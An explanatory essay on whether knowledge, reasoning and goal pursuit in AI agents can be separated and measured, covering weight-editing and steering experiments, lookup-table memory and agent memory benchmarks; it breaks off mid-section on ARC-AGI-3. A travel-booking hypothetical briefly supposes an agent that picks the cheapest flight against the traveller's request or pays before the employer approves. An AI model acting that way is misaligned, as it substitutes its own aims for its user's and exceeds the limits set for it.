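# Knowledge, reasoning and agency in AI systems, and whether long-term goal pursuit can be measured on its own

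## Knowledge, reasoning and agency, and what it means to separate them

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, such as an answer, a translation or computer code. Companies now connect these models to web browsers, email and payment systems so they can work on a task for hours or days with little supervision. The resulting systems hold a great deal of knowledge, reason through problems in several steps, and act towards goals. It is an open question whether these are separate properties or several descriptions of one general competence. A narrower open question is whether anyone can measure a system's pursuit of a goal apart from its ability to reach that goal.

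### From model to agent

A model is a network of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called its weight. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). After training, the weights normally stay the same while people use the model. The facts and patterns in the weights when training ends are the model's stored knowledge.

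The current conversation is held in the context window, not in the weights. This window is the limited input that the model processes each time it produces a response. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a model acts only on what is in the window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists several things that take up space in it: instructions, the conversation so far, lessons from earlier sessions, and outside information that software fetches before each call to the model.

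On its own, a model returns some text and stops. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that acts repeatedly on an environment towards an outcome, by adding a scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as all the fixed parts of an agent other than the weights: standing instructions, code that passes the model's requests to tools, and code that extracts a final answer. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) uses θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts *p*, memory mechanisms *m*, tools *T* and control logic *g*. It uses *X* for the temporary state that changes as the agent works. An agent's behaviour depends jointly on θ and Σ, so a record of that behaviour is evidence about the pair and only indirectly about the model.

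An agent's weights do not change during a task, so anything it finds out and needs later must be kept in the context window or in outside files and databases. This stored information is its task memory.

### One trip, several ways to fail

On a Monday, a traveller in London asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Athens the following month. The conference opens with a dinner at 8 p.m. on a Thursday. The trip may cost at most £900, and the agent must not pay until the traveller's employer has approved the dates, which should happen by Wednesday. The agent has a browser, access to the traveller's email, a payment card and a file for notes.

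A model uses stored knowledge when it recalls that Athens is two hours ahead of London. Working out whether a particular flight arrives in time for the dinner takes reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion through several dependent steps instead of recalling it. A flight that leaves London at 15:00 and takes three hours and forty-five minutes lands at 18:45 London time, which is 20:45 in Athens and too late for the dinner. Whether a question requires reasoning also depends on the model, since one whose weights store that flight's arrival time can give it without calculating. Developers also train some models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* calls these models "reasoning systems" and the written steps "chain of thought".

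Booking the trip takes agency, which includes planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) and execution (carrying them out). Agency also includes something less like a skill, goal-directedness, which is the tendency to use available abilities and resources to reach a goal, though formal definitions differ. The agent shows this tendency when it checks for the employer's approval on Wednesday and searches again if the chosen flight has sold out.

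Each of these can fail while the others work. Suppose Greece changed its entry rules after the model's training ended. The agent books a sensible trip within the limit but wrongly tells the traveller that no entry permit is needed. Only its stored knowledge is at fault. Adding the new rule to the context window confirms this, because the same agent then gets the trip right.

In a pure failure of reasoning, the agent has every fact it needs but still reaches the wrong answer. Suppose it correctly lists the prices for the trip as £310 for the flight, £180 a night for three nights, and £35 each way for the transfer. It then reports that the trip comes in under £900, when the total is £920.

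In the third case, the agent's facts and sums are right. It finds a suitable trip for £850, sees the approval arrive on Wednesday, summarises the options and stops without paying. When the traveller replies "go ahead and pay", it pays without difficulty. The agent had the knowledge and could do every step, but it lacked the tendency to carry on to the outcome the traveller had asked for. This diagnosis is less certain than the other two, because a scaffold that ends every session after a fixed number of steps would produce the same unfinished booking. Someone would have to rule that out before blaming the agent's goal-directedness.

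Most real failures are harder to diagnose. Suppose the agent books the 15:00 flight and the traveller misses the dinner. The booking confirmation would be identical under any of four explanations. The weights may hold the wrong time difference, or they may hold the right one and the model added it incorrectly. The scaffold may have dropped the hour of the dinner from the context window between Monday and Wednesday, so the agent had no reason to avoid the later flight when it booked. Or the agent may have had all the information it needed, including the correct landing time, but chose the flight because it was the cheapest, pursuing a low price instead of what the traveller had asked for.

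So a failed long task does not show which layer failed, and the possible remedies are very different: better facts, better training in reasoning, a better notes file, or a change in what the system tends to do. Success also doesn't show how firmly an agent held its goal if the agent met no obstacles. When the approval comes on time and seats are plentiful, an agent that would have given up at the first sold-out flight books the same trip as one that would have tried six airlines.

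### Ability and propensity

An ability is what a system can do. A propensity is what it tends to do.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in nearly the same words and adds that abilities and task demands together are not enough to predict behaviour, especially for agents. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats more ability as never reducing the chance of success, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. In the trip example, an agent with too weak a tendency to pursue the booking stops at the first obstacle, and one with too strong a tendency pays before the employer has approved the dates.

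Regulators have adopted the distinction between capabilities and propensities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists long-horizon planning among a model's capabilities and "goal-pursuing" among its propensities. It lists access to tools separately, under affordances, along with other features of how a company configures and releases a model. Agency therefore involves both a capability, such as planning a week of work, and a propensity, such as keeping at that work. The *International AI Safety Report* defines alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

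### Four senses of "separable"

The claim that knowledge, reasoning and agency are separable can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that two things are separable in definition, meaning that each can be explained without mentioning the other. Stored knowledge and goal-directedness easily meet this standard, since a printed timetable contains many facts but has no goals. Meeting it shows little, though, because two things can be defined separately even when changing one always changes the other, as with the area and perimeter of a square.

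A second sense concerns the pattern of scores when many AI systems take a test of knowledge, a test of reasoning and a set of long tasks. Knowledge and long-task performance are separable in this sense if the systems that lead on knowledge are no more likely than the rest to lead on long tasks. If all the scores rise together, the abilities are not separable in this sense, but this may be because developers with more data and computing power tend to improve everything at once, rather than because the abilities depend on each other. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem. In *Double Dissociation*, a survey of how researchers reason from brain injuries, Davies (2010) points out that two abilities may fail together after an injury merely because the parts of the brain that support them are next to each other.

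Two capacities are separable in causal effect if intervening on one within a system leaves the other intact. One test is to remove what a model knows about Greece and see whether it can still add up fares. This sense of separability matters most to anyone who wants to repair or restrict a system, and it can hold in one direction only. Taking away an agent's browser ends its ability to book but doesn't affect its arithmetic, whereas destroying its arithmetic would probably impair its booking too.

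Finally, two things may be separate because engineers built them as separate parts. The notes file is separate from the weights in this way, and a developer can open, edit or delete it. By contrast, nobody built one part of the weights for geography and another for arithmetic. When parts are built separately, a change to one can still affect what the other does. If someone deletes the notes file, Wednesday's calculation may fail because a figure is missing, even though no weight has changed. Conversely, training may produce a division of labour inside the weights that nobody designed.

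### Single and double dissociation

The usual evidence for causal separability is a dissociation, a result in which one ability changes while another stays the same. The method comes from the study of brain injury. In a hypothetical example, researchers alter copies of an AI model in three ways, A, B and C, and give each copy two tests. One asks for travel facts from memory. The other supplies all the facts and asks for an itinerary that satisfies several conditions.

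| Copy of the model | Recall test (out of 100) | Reasoning test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90 | 90 |
| Alteration A | 88 | 50 |
| Alteration B | 45 | 87 |
| Alteration C | 10 | 30 |

Alteration A by itself gives a single dissociation, in which reasoning collapses and recall hardly changes. This doesn't establish that A has damaged a part of the model that does the reasoning, because the reasoning test may only be harder. If both tests draw on one common resource, and A has reduced it, performance will fall on the more demanding test and hold up on the easier one. Neuropsychologists call such a result a resource artefact. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) compares it to the way many people can walk normally but can hardly run, even though both use the same legs.

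Alteration B damages recall but spares reasoning. Together with alteration A, it forms a double dissociation, so a single common resource can no longer explain the results. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose both scores depend on one quantity *p*, and neither score ever falls when *p* rises. Copy A beats copy B on recall, so A must have more *p*, but copy B beats copy A on reasoning, so B must have more *p*, which is a contradiction. In Chater and Ganis's comparison, running and throwing doubly dissociate, because a broken leg stops only running and a broken arm stops only throwing. Running and walking do not, since presumably nobody can run but not walk.

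The comparison has to be between copies on the same test, not between tests within one copy. Copy A does better at recall than at reasoning, and copy C does better at reasoning than at recall, but A beats C on both tests. A single resource is enough to explain these results if recall holds up under mild damage and then falls steeply, while reasoning declines more evenly. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore treats the cross-over between patients, where each outperforms the other on one test, as the crucial condition.

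Double dissociations are especially strong evidence against a supposed hierarchy. Davies recounts that in the leading 1960s account of memory, new material passed through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. That account could explain a patient with good short-term memory and ruined long-term memory, but not a patient with the reverse pattern, and opinion shifted towards two routes. Knowledge, reasoning and agency also look like a hierarchy, since an agent seems to need reasoning to act and facts to reason. Agents that reason well but fail at long tasks fit this hierarchy, whereas a system that stayed effective over a long task after losing much of its reasoning would be evidence against it.

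Even a proper double dissociation does not prove that a system has a separate part for each task. Chater and Ganis studied a small memory circuit that could either repeat each incoming symbol or hold on to one symbol and ignore the rest. The circuit consists of seven simple logic gates, with no separate subsystem for either task. When they worked through the ways of damaging it, five kinds of damage removed only the repeating, nine removed only the holding, and sixteen removed both, a pattern that suggests one module for each task. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks, including artificial neural networks, without separable modules.

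Davies accepts such counterexamples but denies that they invalidate the method. On Davies's account, a double dissociation supports separate parts when separate parts explain it better than the alternatives do. This is how evidence supports theories in any science, and it falls short of proof. One alternative is that both tasks use the same two parts in different proportions, so that damage to one part hurts recall more and damage to the other hurts reasoning more. This alternative is serious for a language model, which has a single set of weights. A double dissociation between recall and reasoning would count heavily against one undivided competence, but it would leave open whether the model has separate mechanisms for each or shared mechanisms that the two tasks use in different proportions.

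## Stored knowledge and reasoning inside a model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove what a language model had memorised without specifying which passages or facts to target. They edited the weights of OLMo 2 7B, an openly available model with seven billion weights, and tested which abilities remained.

### Removing the rarely used parts of the weights

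The method relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. Changing many weights at once, by small amounts in fixed proportions, moves them in one direction in the space of possible weights. The loss has high curvature in a direction if it rises faster and faster as the weights move that way, and low curvature if it barely changes.

On a single memorised passage the curvature is high, because a small change to the relevant weights is enough to spoil an exact recitation. Averaged over many texts, the curvature in those same directions is low. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where the researchers work, explains why. Each memorised passage depends on directions that few other texts use, so moving along one of them barely changes the average loss. Directions that many kinds of text use have higher average curvature,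 because disturbing them raises the loss on almost every text. The flattest directions should therefore hold much of the memorised material.

OLMo 2 7B processes text in 32 successive layers, and each layer multiplies its input by several large grids of weights, or matrices. To estimate the curvature for a matrix *W*, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens (words and pieces of words) through the model. They recorded the numbers *a* that entered the matrix and the gradients *g* at its output, which show how the loss would respond if the output changed. Averaging gave them two summary matrices:

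A = average of aaᵀ  and  G = average of ggᵀ

They then split each summary into independent directions. Each input direction vⱼ has a number μⱼ, which is large if the matrix's inputs often lie along that direction. Each output direction uᵢ has a number λᵢ, which is large if the loss is sensitive to that direction. The product λᵢμⱼ approximates the curvature for the pair, so the corresponding piece of the weights matters on average only if both numbers are large.

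The original matrix is a sum of such pieces, one for each pair of directions:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ,  where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Merullo and colleagues ranked the pieces by λᵢμⱼ, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited only two matrices in each of three layers (23, 24 and 25). They used known memorised passages only to choose the layers and the strength of the edit. They then gave the original and edited models the same tests.

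| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Historical quotations: 99.9% to 16.1% |
| Maths that involves a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% | School word problems (GSM8K): 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Facts from the weights ("closed book") | 74–86% | TriviaQA: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Facts from a supplied text ("open book") | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0% to 72.0% |
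| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions of TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. After the edit, the model scored 13 points lower when it had to answer from its weights, but only 4 points lower when it was given the relevant page. So the edit mainly damaged retrieval from the weights, not the ability to understand a question or find an answer in a text.

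After the edit, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original level. The method therefore separates widely used parts of the weights from rarely used ones, which is not quite the same as separating reasoning from knowledge.

The difference is clearest in arithmetic, which in these results got worse along with factual recall, although most people would class it with logic as a kind of reasoning. One school problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model wrote out the same steps and reached 20, 80 and 160. The original model added these to get 260, and the edited one got 220. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. On university-level exam questions,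 the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Goodfire compares this to people doing mental arithmetic with memorised multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues also allow that the model may not have memorised individual sums, and that exact calculation may instead need specialised machinery that the model uses for few texts. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

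### Why this is not yet a double dissociation

The edit lowers recall while logical reasoning holds up, which is a single dissociation. It also does some general damage, since the edited model predicts ordinary text less well. Recall was the easier test for the original model, which scored 78.0% on TriviaQA and only 40.4% on logic puzzles about the order of five objects. The edit lowered the TriviaQA score and left the puzzle score unchanged, so the dissociation isn't a resource artefact caused by recall being the harder test.

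A double dissociation also requires a change that damages logical reasoning but spares factual recall. Merullo and colleagues removed only low-curvature pieces of the weights. Removing the high-curvature pieces might not have this effect, because so many kinds of text depend on them that recall would probably fail too.

BalancedSubnet, a rival method in the same paper, comes closer. It learns which individual weights to delete so that a model forgets a given list of passages. A copy of OLMo edited this way scored 76.6% on TriviaQA, against 64.8% for the copy with the curvature edit, but it did worse at judging whether arguments are valid (45.2% against 52.0%). This is the right kind of cross-over, but it isn't consistent, because the BalancedSubnet copy did better on puzzles about the order of seven objects (36.0% against 30.4%). That copy also tends to produce nonsense when given memorised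 text, and occasionally when given ordinary text, so some of its low scores may come from garbled output rather than worse reasoning.

### One direction between recall and reasoning

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, without changing its weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with four models, each with seven to nine billion weights.

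They collected questions that mainly require reasoning, such as school maths problems, and questions that mainly require recall, such as obscure facts. For a large set of exam questions, they asked another model, GPT-4o, to rate how much reasoning each one needed. They recorded the activations at the last token of every question and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation on reasoning questions) − (average activation on recall questions)

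The resulting direction, *r*, runs from typical recall to typical reasoning. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, an exam question's position along *r* had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of the question. Programming tasks, which require both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the direction, so Hong and colleagues also intervened by adding a multiple of *r* to the activations as the model ran, replacing *h* with *h* + α*r*. A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative α towards recall. They chose the strength using a separate set of questions. Pushing Llama towards reasoning raised its score on the reasoning-heavy exam questions from 24.2% to 33.5%, and on school maths from 49.0% to 53.1%. Pushing it towards recall raised its score on the other exam questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. The effect varied widely between models.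 On the reasoning-heavy exam questions, Google's Gemma 2 gained 15.5 points and Mistral 7B gained less than one.

In one example, Llama reasoned that a sound with four times the frequency would travel at a quarter of the speed. After Hong and colleagues pushed its activations towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on the frequency. They found 184 such questions, where the model's answer was wrong and its activations lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Pushing the activations to the other side corrected 21% of the answers. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the set contained no right answers that the push could have made wrong.

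More tellingly, a copy of the model pushed towards reasoning does better on maths but worse on recall than a copy pushed towards recall. As α fell, pushing the model towards recall, accuracy on recall-heavy exam questions rose steadily. Strong pushes in that direction lowered accuracy on maths, especially on a test that changes the numbers in familiar problems so that memorised answers don't work.

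This cross-over rules out a single resource that benefits both abilities, but a single quantity could still benefit one at the expense of the other, and the position along *r* may be such a quantity. The steering results are good evidence that these models work differently when recalling and when reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they have separate parts for each.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether such a direction stays the same when a model receives further training. Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 400 questions, half of them maths problems and half factual. Position along one direction correctly sorted 99.75% of the questions. Nabi then examined a public version of the same model after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The two groups of questions were still almost perfectly separable, but along a different direction.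 The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle. A developer who measures a "reasoning direction" once and keeps using it during later training may be relying on an outdated one.

Nabi also found that a simple classifier could sort 96% of the questions correctly using only their words, so the direction may reflect the vocabulary of maths problems as much as any reasoning process. Nabi did not try steering the model, so this result does not contradict the gains that Hong and colleagues reported. It does mean that a clean separation between two groups of activations is weak evidence without a supporting intervention.

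### Moving static knowledge into a table

Engineers can build a division between stored knowledge and reasoning into a model, rather than look for one that training happened to produce. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, describes a system called Engram that does this by giving a language model a large table for looking up fixed associations.

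An ordinary model uses several layers to identify even a familiar name. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis of a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first three layers represent the last word as a country, the next two as a royal title, and only the sixth as the particular woman. Layers used this way are not available for anything harder.

Engram replaces some of this work with a lookup. At two points in the network, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far, ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any phrase into a row number, selects a row of the table. Different phrases sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length and joins the rows they select into one list of numbers, *e*. Training determines what the rows contain, but the row numbers depend only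 on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary, cheaper memory. In a test with a table of 100 billion weights, this slowed the model by less than 3%.

The same words can mean different things in different places, so a gate controls how much of the retrieved material enters the model's calculations. It compares the material with the current activation *h*, which reflects the wider context:

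gate = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

Here *k* is a transformed version of *e*, norm rescales each list of numbers to a standard size, *d* is the length of the lists, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the retrieved material by the gate before using it. The gate is close to 1 when the material fits the context and close to 0 when it clashes, so clashing material has almost no effect.

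A lookup table uses weights that could otherwise go to other parts of the model. DeepSeek's models contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so most of the weights are idle at any moment. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of weights and the computation per token constant while varying the share of idle weights given to the table instead of to experts. The loss followed a U-shaped curve. In a model of about ten billion weights, the loss was 1.7248 with no table and fell to 1.7109 when the table took about a fifth of the idle weights. With larger tables the loss rose again, and when the table took about three-fifths of the idle weights, the model was no better than one without a table. Lookup and computation are therefore only partial substitutes for each other.

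Cheng and colleagues then trained two models of about 27 billion weights on the same text, one with a table and fewer experts, the other with experts alone. The model with the table scored 55.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 5.0 points higher than the other model. It led by 3.0 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. (The paper's abstract gives 3.4, which matches the lead on a revised edition, MMLU-Redux.) Its lead was smaller on the two tests closest to pure recall, at 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, but it led by 4.7 points on a Chinese-language exam.

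Surprisingly, a table of fixed phrases helps reasoning more than recall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the table frees layers for other work. They found that activations in the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model, as if the Engram model had gained extra depth. If they are right, recall and reasoning compete for the same layers in an ordinary model. The two would then be distinct but not independent, because reducing the work of recall leaves more layers for reasoning.

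Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table's output in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original values, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. This matches the curvature experiment, where the model got worse at answering from its weights but could still mostly answer from a supplied text. Cheng and colleagues did not report the effect on reasoning, so their experiment shows that many of the facts are in the table, but not whether the model could reason without them. A drop in reasoning scores would also be hard to interpret, because the rest of the network had learned to work with the table, and switching it off could disrupt a complex task for reasons unrelated to lost knowledge.

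Adding a store of knowledge to a model can also lower its performance. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added Engram-style tables to two existing models and tested them on chemistry problems and laboratory procedures in biology. They grouped the questions by the kind of difficulty the original model had with them. On questions the original model had answered inconsistently, the table raised biology scores by about 2 points but lowered chemistry scores by about 4. On chemistry questions where the original model had made faulty steps, the table raised scores by 4.7 points.

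The best place for the table also varied by task. Late layers worked best for finding errors in a procedure and middle layers for answering questions about one, while the model put steps in order most accurately with no table at all. Bi and colleagues then built a router that uses features of each question to decide whether to consult the table, at which layers and how strongly. In the comparisons they present, the router did better than consulting the table equally often at random. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and adding a table to a finished model differs from training a model with one. Still, the losses suggest that even separately stored knowledge becomes part of the model's calculation once it is retrieved, and that an irrelevant association can spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

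### The "cognitive core" and the need for knowledge

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a model might reason better if it knew less. He thinks that training on internet text has two unrelated effects, filling a model with knowledge and producing general procedures for solving problems. In his view, models then rely too much on the knowledge and cope badly with anything unlike what is online. Karpathy would remove most of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", a model that can think, notices when it doesn't know something and looks it up. Leading models at the time had about a trillion weights, and he guessed that a core might eventually need only a billion.

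Goodfire quotes this proposal in its account of the curvature edit, and the edit supports part of it. Exact recitation almost disappeared while most logical reasoning survived. But the edited model retained most of its factual knowledge, so it was far from a core without knowledge. There is also little sign that losing memorized material improved its reasoning. Some logic scores rose by up to 4.8 points, but the average over the 27 tasks in BBH fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. The largest losses were in counting and arithmetic, so a core made this way would need at least a calculator.

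In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case for decoupling knowledge and reasoning. They asked leading models of 2024 to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules and worked examples in the instructions. The tasks were easy in a familiar language such as Python. In one of the obscure languages, OpenAI's o1 printed two-letter words correctly about 65% of the time but sorted a list of five items only 1% of the time. GPT-4o scored 13% and 0% on the same tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was tied to the forms in which they had learned it.

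These scores are not evidence about current models, and the test does not isolate reasoning as well as it seems to. To print a letter in that language, a program has to build up the letter's numerical code with a few counting commands. A model could understand the task and still fail at the arithmetic, which the curvature edit groups with recall.

Han and colleagues also blame the order of training. They compared a program that learned to play Go on a small board only by trial and error with others that imitated expert games first and then improved by trial and error. The first program won 66% of its games against an opponent that had to stay fairly close to the expert style, and 92% against one that had to stay closer still. They accept that the two kinds of program could end up equally good with unlimited training and no requirement to stay close to the expert style, but they suspect that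 imitating human text traps language models in a similar way. They propose teaching a model to reason first, through rewards on artificial tasks with few symbols, and keeping its facts in an external memory that it learns to consult a little at a time.

Han and colleagues also discuss the view that knowledge and reasoning are too intertwined to separate. Someone choosing a cup for unbearably hot coffee will probably prefer porcelain to metal, but it is hard to say whether they remember what people usually do or work out what the heat would do to the metal. Han and colleagues reply that it is often efficient to store a conclusion instead of deriving it every time. They ask only that a system be able to separate knowledge from reasoning when it meets something new.

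That reply works less well for expert reasoning, where knowledge determines which questions a person thinks to ask. A travel agent that has never heard of entry permits will not look up whether the traveller needs one. Karpathy concedes that a model needs a basic curriculum of knowledge because it can't think if it has to look everything up. The curvature experiment offers some support, since the edit lowered scores on university-level exam questions from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry and from 34.5% to 30.1% in health. Chemistry involves calculation, though, so lost knowledge may not be the whole cause. Engram supports moving some knowledge out of the layers that do the reasoning, but not doing without it, since the model that did better on BBH also did slightly better on tests of recall.

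## Memory and software around the model

When the agent in the Athens example resumes work on Wednesday, the destination, the £900 limit and the instruction to wait for the employer's approval must all come from its task memory. The scaffold controls how much of that memory reaches the model.

### Keeping a goal in view as the context fills

The simplest scaffold appends everything that happens to the context window and sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds *s* tokens, the prompt at step *n* is *ns* tokens long, and by then the model has read this many tokens in total:

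s + 2s + … + ns = sn(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 500 tokens to the prompt, the thousandth prompt is 500,000 tokens long, and all thousand prompts together total about 250 million tokens. Providers can reuse some of the computation from earlier steps, which makes the run cheaper but doesn't shorten the prompts.

Eventually the history grows too long for the model's context window, and some scaffolds then drop the oldest text first. On the Athens trip, the agent would lose the traveller's original request, including the dinner, but keep pages of flight prices, unless the scaffold makes an exception for that request.

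Other scaffolds replace the older history with a summary, which is called compaction. A summary takes up little space, but it can omit instructions. For example, "find a trip to Athens for under £900" leaves out the instruction to wait for approval before paying.

A scaffold can also keep the full record in outside files or a database and fetch the parts that seem relevant by matching keywords or comparing meanings. This method, called retrieval, depends on searching for the right thing. For example, a search for cheap flights may not bring back a relevant note about a dinner.

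The last option is to leave out the raw history altogether and build each prompt afresh, with a reserved place for the instructions.

### Removing one layer of memory at a time

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this last kind to play Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player chooses a route, collects cards and uses them in a long series of fights. A typical game took 80 minutes and required 67 strategic decisions from the main model. The scaffold handled roughly 500 smaller choices with fixed rules or a faster model. People win only 16% of games at the lowest difficulty, and five frontier-model configurations won no games in a public test.

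For each strategic decision, the scaffold builds a new prompt from five layers: fixed instructions, a format for the current situation and its legal moves, relevant rules of the game, summaries of earlier games, and strategy guides that appear when the situation matches a trigger. The main part of the prompt stays at about 5,000 tokens however long the game lasts, and an experimenter can remove one layer without changing the others.

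Cheng, Jiang and colleagues compared five versions at the lowest difficulty, all using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A win scores 100 points, and a loss scores according to how far the agent got.

| Version of the agent | Wins in 10 games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no guides or summaries | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no guides or summaries | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and guides written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
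| Full prompt and guides filled in from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, guides written by people, and summaries of earlier games | 6 | 82.1 |

Ten games per version are too few to tell a real effect from luck. If the first and third versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 wins against 6 would occur in about 37% of such experiments. Pooling the games gives 18 wins in 30 with guides and 7 in 20 without, but a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The comparison that isolates the guides, 4 wins against 6, is weaker still. The summaries of earlier games brought no further wins.

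None of the versions showed what happens when an agent loses its goal, because the fixed instructions stayed in every prompt and the layers that were added or removed mostly held lessons from earlier games. The current game state also shows most of what a player needs to know about the game so far, such as the cards collected and the health remaining. By contrast, an airline's website doesn't show an agent booking a trip whether the employer has approved the dates.

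Changing the model affected scores more than changing the memory. With the basic prompt, Gemini averaged 70.4 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro 41.3 and Qwen 3.6 27B 14.6. Adding the guides and summaries, which drew on Gemini's games, raised the averages of Gemini and Qwen by about 12 points each but lowered DeepSeek's by 7.5. Qwen and DeepSeek played only five games per version and won none, so their changes could be noise. Still, DeepSeek's drop is a reason not to assume that good notes help every model.

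Cheng, Jiang and colleagues also ran two public agents that append the full history to the prompt, again with Gemini. Neither won any of its five games, and in the worst case the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. This is weak evidence against appending history, because these agents differed from the main one in many other ways, and one kept attempting invalid moves. The researchers leave for later work a controlled test that keeps the same scaffold and changes only the history.

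### Testing memory on its own

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) presents MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that tests memory more directly. An agent receives a long text in pieces, each with an instruction to memorise it, and must answer questions after the last piece. Most of the texts are between 100,000 and 1.4 million tokens long. The questions cover four competencies, and the table gives average scores for four of the agents.

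| Competency | Example | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with keyword search | GPT-4o-mini with MemGPT | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate retrieval | Find a fact in a long document | 49.2 | 60.5 | 34.3 | 74.4 |
| Test-time learning | Learn from examples to sort bank customers' messages | 48.6 | 44.5 | 40.8 | 48.6 |
| Long-range understanding | Summarise a novel | 46.2 | 35.6 | 22.4 | 66.2 |
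| Selective forgetting | Use the newest version of a fact | 25.0 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 53.0 |

Without added software, a model can use only as much recent text as fits in its context window. Keyword search helped GPT-4o-mini find particular facts but made it worse at tasks that depend on the whole text, because a search returns only fragments. MemGPT, a scaffold that lets the model search and update its own memory in repeated steps, did worse than the context window alone in all four areas tested.

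The benefit of a better model also depended on the scaffold. On a smaller set of tests, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini raised the average only from 38.8 to 40.2 with keyword search, but from 15.9 to 25.6 with MIRIX, another scaffold in which the model manages its own memory. A stronger model seems to help more when the scaffold leaves more decisions to it.

Selective forgetting is the competency closest to keeping a goal up to date. A traveller who moves a trip by a week expects the agent to drop the old dates. Hu and colleagues numbered the facts in order and told the agents to prefer the highest number, yet no agent scored above 28% on questions that combine several facts. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 80% on such questions when the text was 6,000 tokens long, but 14% at 32,000. It could evidently do the reasoning, but failed when the relevant facts were in a longer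 text. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The benchmark also tests only question answering, so it would not detect an agent that states the new dates correctly but books the old ones.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of forgetting

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no instructions. An agent has to explore, infer the rules, work out what counts as winning and then win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If the scaffold doesn't carry the agent's idea of the goal forward to the next move, the agent may have to work it out again.

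OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to ARC Prize's scaffold. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act, and the scaffold discarded it after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also cut off the oldest part.

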